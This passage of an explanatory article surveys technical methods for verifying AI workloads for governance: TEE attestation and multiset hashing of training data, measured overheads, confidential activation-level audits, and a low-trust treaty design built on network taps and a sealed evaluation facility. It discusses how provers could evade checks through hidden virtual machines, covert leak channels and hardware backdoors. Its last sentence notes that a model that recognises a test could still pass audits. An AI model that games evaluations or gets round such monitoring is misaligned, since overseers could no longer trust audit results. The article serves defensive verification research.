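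Training data raises a practical difficulty. A large dataset doesn't fit into the TEE's memory, so it stays on a disk that the provider controls, and the training program reads the records in random order. If the TEE hashed the dataset once at the start, the provider could change it afterwards. If it hashed the records one after another as it read them, each order would give a different result. The team's solution is a multiset hash, which multiplies the hashes of the individual records:

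M = h(d₁, 1) · h(d₂, 2) · h(d₃, 3) · … mod q

Here dᵢ is a record, i is its position in the dataset and q is a large prime number. Suppose q is 101 and three records have the hashes 5, 12 and 40. Multiplied in any order, the hashes give 2,400, which leaves a remainder of 77 when divided by 101. Including the position stops the provider from supplying record 7 when the program requests record 3. The real q has 2,048 bits, and each record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds. A hash tree like the one for the weights would also detect altered records read in any order, probably with less computing, but someone would have to build the tree beforehand.

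Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the extra time on a server with Intel TDX and an H100. Both time columns are for runs inside the TEE, and the first four rows are for datasets on disk.

| Operation | Without proof | With proof | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics for a collection of books | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 (0.124 billion weights) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
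| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| A conversation of 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| A single answer | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

According to the abstract, the overhead is below 11% for common operations. That is slightly too low even by the paper's own tables, where the extra time is divided by the new total instead of the original time, but the difference hardly matters. The single answer took so long because the system hashed the whole model for it. A server that hashes the model once at start-up avoids most of this delay.

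The small scale of the experiments is a more serious limit. The only model the team trained from scratch is tiny by current standards, and the largest it fine-tuned has 8 billion weights. Developers train large models on thousands of GPUs, but the paper leaves proofs of distributed training to future work. It also excludes physical attacks and side channels, so its formal security proof assumes nobody has extracted an attestation key.

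### Looking inside a model without taking it away

Auditors often want to see more than a model's answers. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report a trial by their company, Tinfoil, and Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels. They call the arrangement a "verifiable clean room". The laboratory supplies its weights, the auditor supplies its test, and both get proof of what ran. The auditor may also capture the model's activations, steer them to see how the answers change, and study which parts of the model handle which tokens.

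The trial used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200s. To read the activations, Pour Demain used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that attaches small pieces of Python code to the model's layers. With vllm-lens running, confidential mode increased the time by 33–38% (33% for GLM-5.1). Without it, the increase for GLM-5.1 was 6.7%.

The increase comes mainly from running without CUDA graphs, which vLLM normally uses. The tool switches them off because replaying a graph would skip the Python code, and confidential mode slows down each of the many separate commands that replace them. When the team switched off the graphs without attaching the tool, the increase was still 33%.

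These percentages compare protected and unprotected runs with the same settings. In one set of tests, an ordinary run took 0.445 seconds and a protected run with the tool took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long. Most of the slowdown came from switching off the graphs, which made even the unprotected run about 3.5 times slower. A fivefold slowdown is acceptable for an audit that takes a few days. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the graphs for all layers except those the auditor wants to observe.

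Activations can also reveal the weights. If an auditor records the inputs and outputs of an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix for 8,192 sufficiently different tokens, they can calculate the whole matrix. The software in the TEE therefore has to limit what the auditor can take away. Pour Demain's design includes such limits, and they are presumably the part of the system a laboratory would examine most closely. On H200s, the confidential mode for eight GPUs also leaves the traffic between them unencrypted, so the laboratory would have to trust whoever guards the server.

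The method worked on a very large model in the trial, but McCann-Sayles and Verma name no laboratory that has submitted a secret model to such an audit. Developers may not accept the method, since even the size of a model's weights can be a trade secret.

### What developers have built so far

Several large companies already run models in TEEs, mostly to keep data private. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) lists designs from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil among those in production. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a research report on confidential inference.

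Trusted execution environments can protect a customer's prompts or a model's weights from the operator. When they are used to protect the weights, only the owner of the weights needs to verify the attestation. The owner already knows the weights and software, so they don't need to publish a root hash or reference values. A company can therefore protect its weights well while the public still cannot check which model wrote an answer.

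Gloria Z argues that the step from privacy to public verification is fairly small, because an auditor can request the same attestation that a customer's software requests. The company would still have to add the commitment and the signed answers, and make sure the measurement is complete. Trail of Bits, a security firm, examined WhatsApp's design and stressed that the measurement might omit settings that affect the software's behaviour, such as feature flags and start-up options.

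Outsiders can read the measured software if it is public, but a leading laboratory may consider its inference program almost as valuable as its weights. It could instead show the program to a few auditors under a confidentiality agreement, and everyone else would have to rely on the auditors' judgement. Gloria Z leaves open whether a company can hide its architecture and methods without making the system impossible to audit.

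### When the two sides share no trusted chip

All these methods assume both sides trust the chip's maker. If the United States and China agreed to run only approved models, each would have reason to doubt the other's hardware. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a design for this case. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, presents it as a working draft for others to criticise.

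The paper calls the side that runs the data centre the prover and the side that wants evidence the verifier. In outline, the system works like this:

1. The two sides enclose the prover's AI chips in sealed units, each of which can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. A unit for answering requests might contain a few hundred chips.
2. A network tap on each cable hashes the traffic in small groups of packets. The tap is a simple device that nobody can reprogram, and it sends out only hashes.
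3. An optical splitter delivers the same hashes to both sides. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap isn't sending anything else.
4. The prover keeps the traffic, along with a list of which hashes belong to which request.
5. Later the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching traffic, the weights and the settings to a sealed evaluation facility inside its own data centre.
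6. At least three small clusters in the facility check the hashes and run the model again. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last. A result leaves the facility only if they agree, and normally it says only that the selected hashes passed.

The hashes commit the prover to what its machines received and sent, much as the root hash of 1 March commits the provider to its weights. If the treaty requires each side to register a commitment to each of its models, the evaluation facility can also check that the weights belong to an approved model. The verifier learns this without seeing the weights or any user's prompt.

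The verifier doesn't have to trust the fast AI chips that repeat the computation. The verifier's own small computer sends the chips the input, withholds the output that the prover claimed, and then compares the two outputs. A sabotaged chip has no information about which false result to produce, so it can pass only by doing the computation correctly. The small computer can be simple enough for experts to verify every part of its logic, which would be infeasible for a modern GPU.

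The only components that both sides must be able to trust contain no digital logic. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The prover receives each outgoing signal electronically and resends it at its own pace, so a malicious device can't hide a message in the timing or colour of the light. The verifier gets a copy of the new signal and can check that the prover hasn't altered the contents.

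### Sampling, reproducibility and leaks

As with random audits of a provider's answers, the verifier needs few checks. If 3,000 randomly chosen computations all pass, it can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of all computations broke the rules. Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden. Such a state can't keep trying as an open attacker could, because one failed attempt would expose it.

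The re-runs must match the original exactly, or the prover could hide data in the small differences. Cankaya believes exact matches are possible without special kernels if the prover records the batch size as well as its hardware and software. An emulator can then repeat the additions in the original order, even on a different processor. If this method works in general, a provider could reproduce an answer without storing other customers' prompts. So far Cankaya has demonstrated it on one model with 4 billion weights, using an emulator that isn't optimised for speed. If exact matching doesn't work, the fallback is a test that tolerates small differences.

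Zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace the evaluation facility. At zkLLM's speed, which Cankaya uses as a benchmark, 100 GPUs could produce about 10,800 proofs a day for a 13-billion-weight model. That would be enough to rule out violations in more than about 0.03% of the computations. But the proofs would have to cover the model's actual rounding, and no one has yet solved how to do this.

Even a small leak from the evaluation facility could matter, because the verifier's devices handle the prover's secrets there. At 1,000 bits per second, a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a confidential message of 1,000 characters would take only eight seconds. Cankaya therefore demands much stricter protection for the evaluation facility than for the rest of the data centre, and points out that the facility may need only three server racks. A device could also leak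 one bit by deliberately producing an error, so the two sides must agree on how many errors to tolerate.

A failed hash check could mean cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The treaty collapses if the verifier treats every failure as a violation, but a verifier that accepts every excuse lets the prover cheat and blame the equipment. The paper calls for an agreed procedure for reaching a clear finding, but doesn't propose one.

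Nobody has built the whole system. Network taps and optical splitters are sold commercially, but engineers have not yet shown that the splitters work at the speeds of the fastest AI networks, or decided how to install and power the taps securely. The closest precedents for the evaluation facility come from nuclear arms control, where devices analyse a warhead and show inspectors only whether it passed. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

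### Should a treaty rely on TEEs?

Cankaya rejects TEEs as the foundation because they depend on a single company's supply chain. A government can't be sure that a foreign chipmaker would refuse if its own government demanded a key or a hidden flaw. Inspecting the chips can't rule out a hidden flaw, because researchers have built a hardware backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Arms-control experts tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

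Gloria Z, who wrote the post on TEEs during a fellowship at MIRI and doesn't speak for the institute, is more hopeful. Cloud companies already offer TEEs, and customers pay for the privacy, so businesses have their own reasons to fix many of the faults. A treaty could build on that work instead of forcing companies to install equipment they don't want. This approach would also make mass surveillance unnecessary, since an auditor would check how the software handles conversations without reading them. Gloria Z considers most security flaws in TEEs fixable and is encouraged by projects that publish their chip designs.

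But the same post lists serious gaps. The owner of the data centre can open the machines, so the physical attacks on attestation keys apply in full. Whoever controls the manufacturer's keys can sign a false report without having a chip at all, and Gloria Z sees no settled solution to this. An attestation also describes only one virtual machine, and the owner could start another one beside it that runs something else. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its owner hides 1% of that capacity. The hidden part performs

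100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

and reaches 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in about 116 days.

Cankaya's argument is currently stronger for rival states, because a state that hosts the machines has the access, money and motive to extract an attestation key. Network taps would also record traffic from a second virtual machine, which an attestation of the first would not cover. Competing companies are better placed to use TEEs, because they can rent machines from a third party that neither controls.

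One reader of *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* on the discussion site LessWrong thought that governments would gain only a little from knowing where the large data centres are and what code they run. Another objected that companies have spent decades using TEEs to restrict what people can do with their own devices, and that nothing good can come of the technology. That objection is stronger for phones and home computers than for a data centre whose owner has agreed to inspections.

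The biggest gap in Cankaya's design is that it doesn't cover data centres the verifier doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposed the kind of tap the design relies on, also excludes undeclared computing. When a reader raised the problem, Cankaya agreed that it is very important but left it out because the solutions seem more political than technical. Any treaty would therefore need a way to track chips from the factory onwards.

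Cankaya and one reader of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* also disagreed about how much the system should try to prove. Cankaya wants evidence identifying every pass through a model, so that inspectors can later check for any kind of violation. The reader replied that a first defence doesn't have to verify each computation conclusively, and that securing the perimeter is more urgent. In another exchange, about models whose training nobody had verified, the answer was to begin with inference and audit finished models until methods for checking training are ready. Those audits would be tests of the kind described above, and a model that recognises a test could still pass them.
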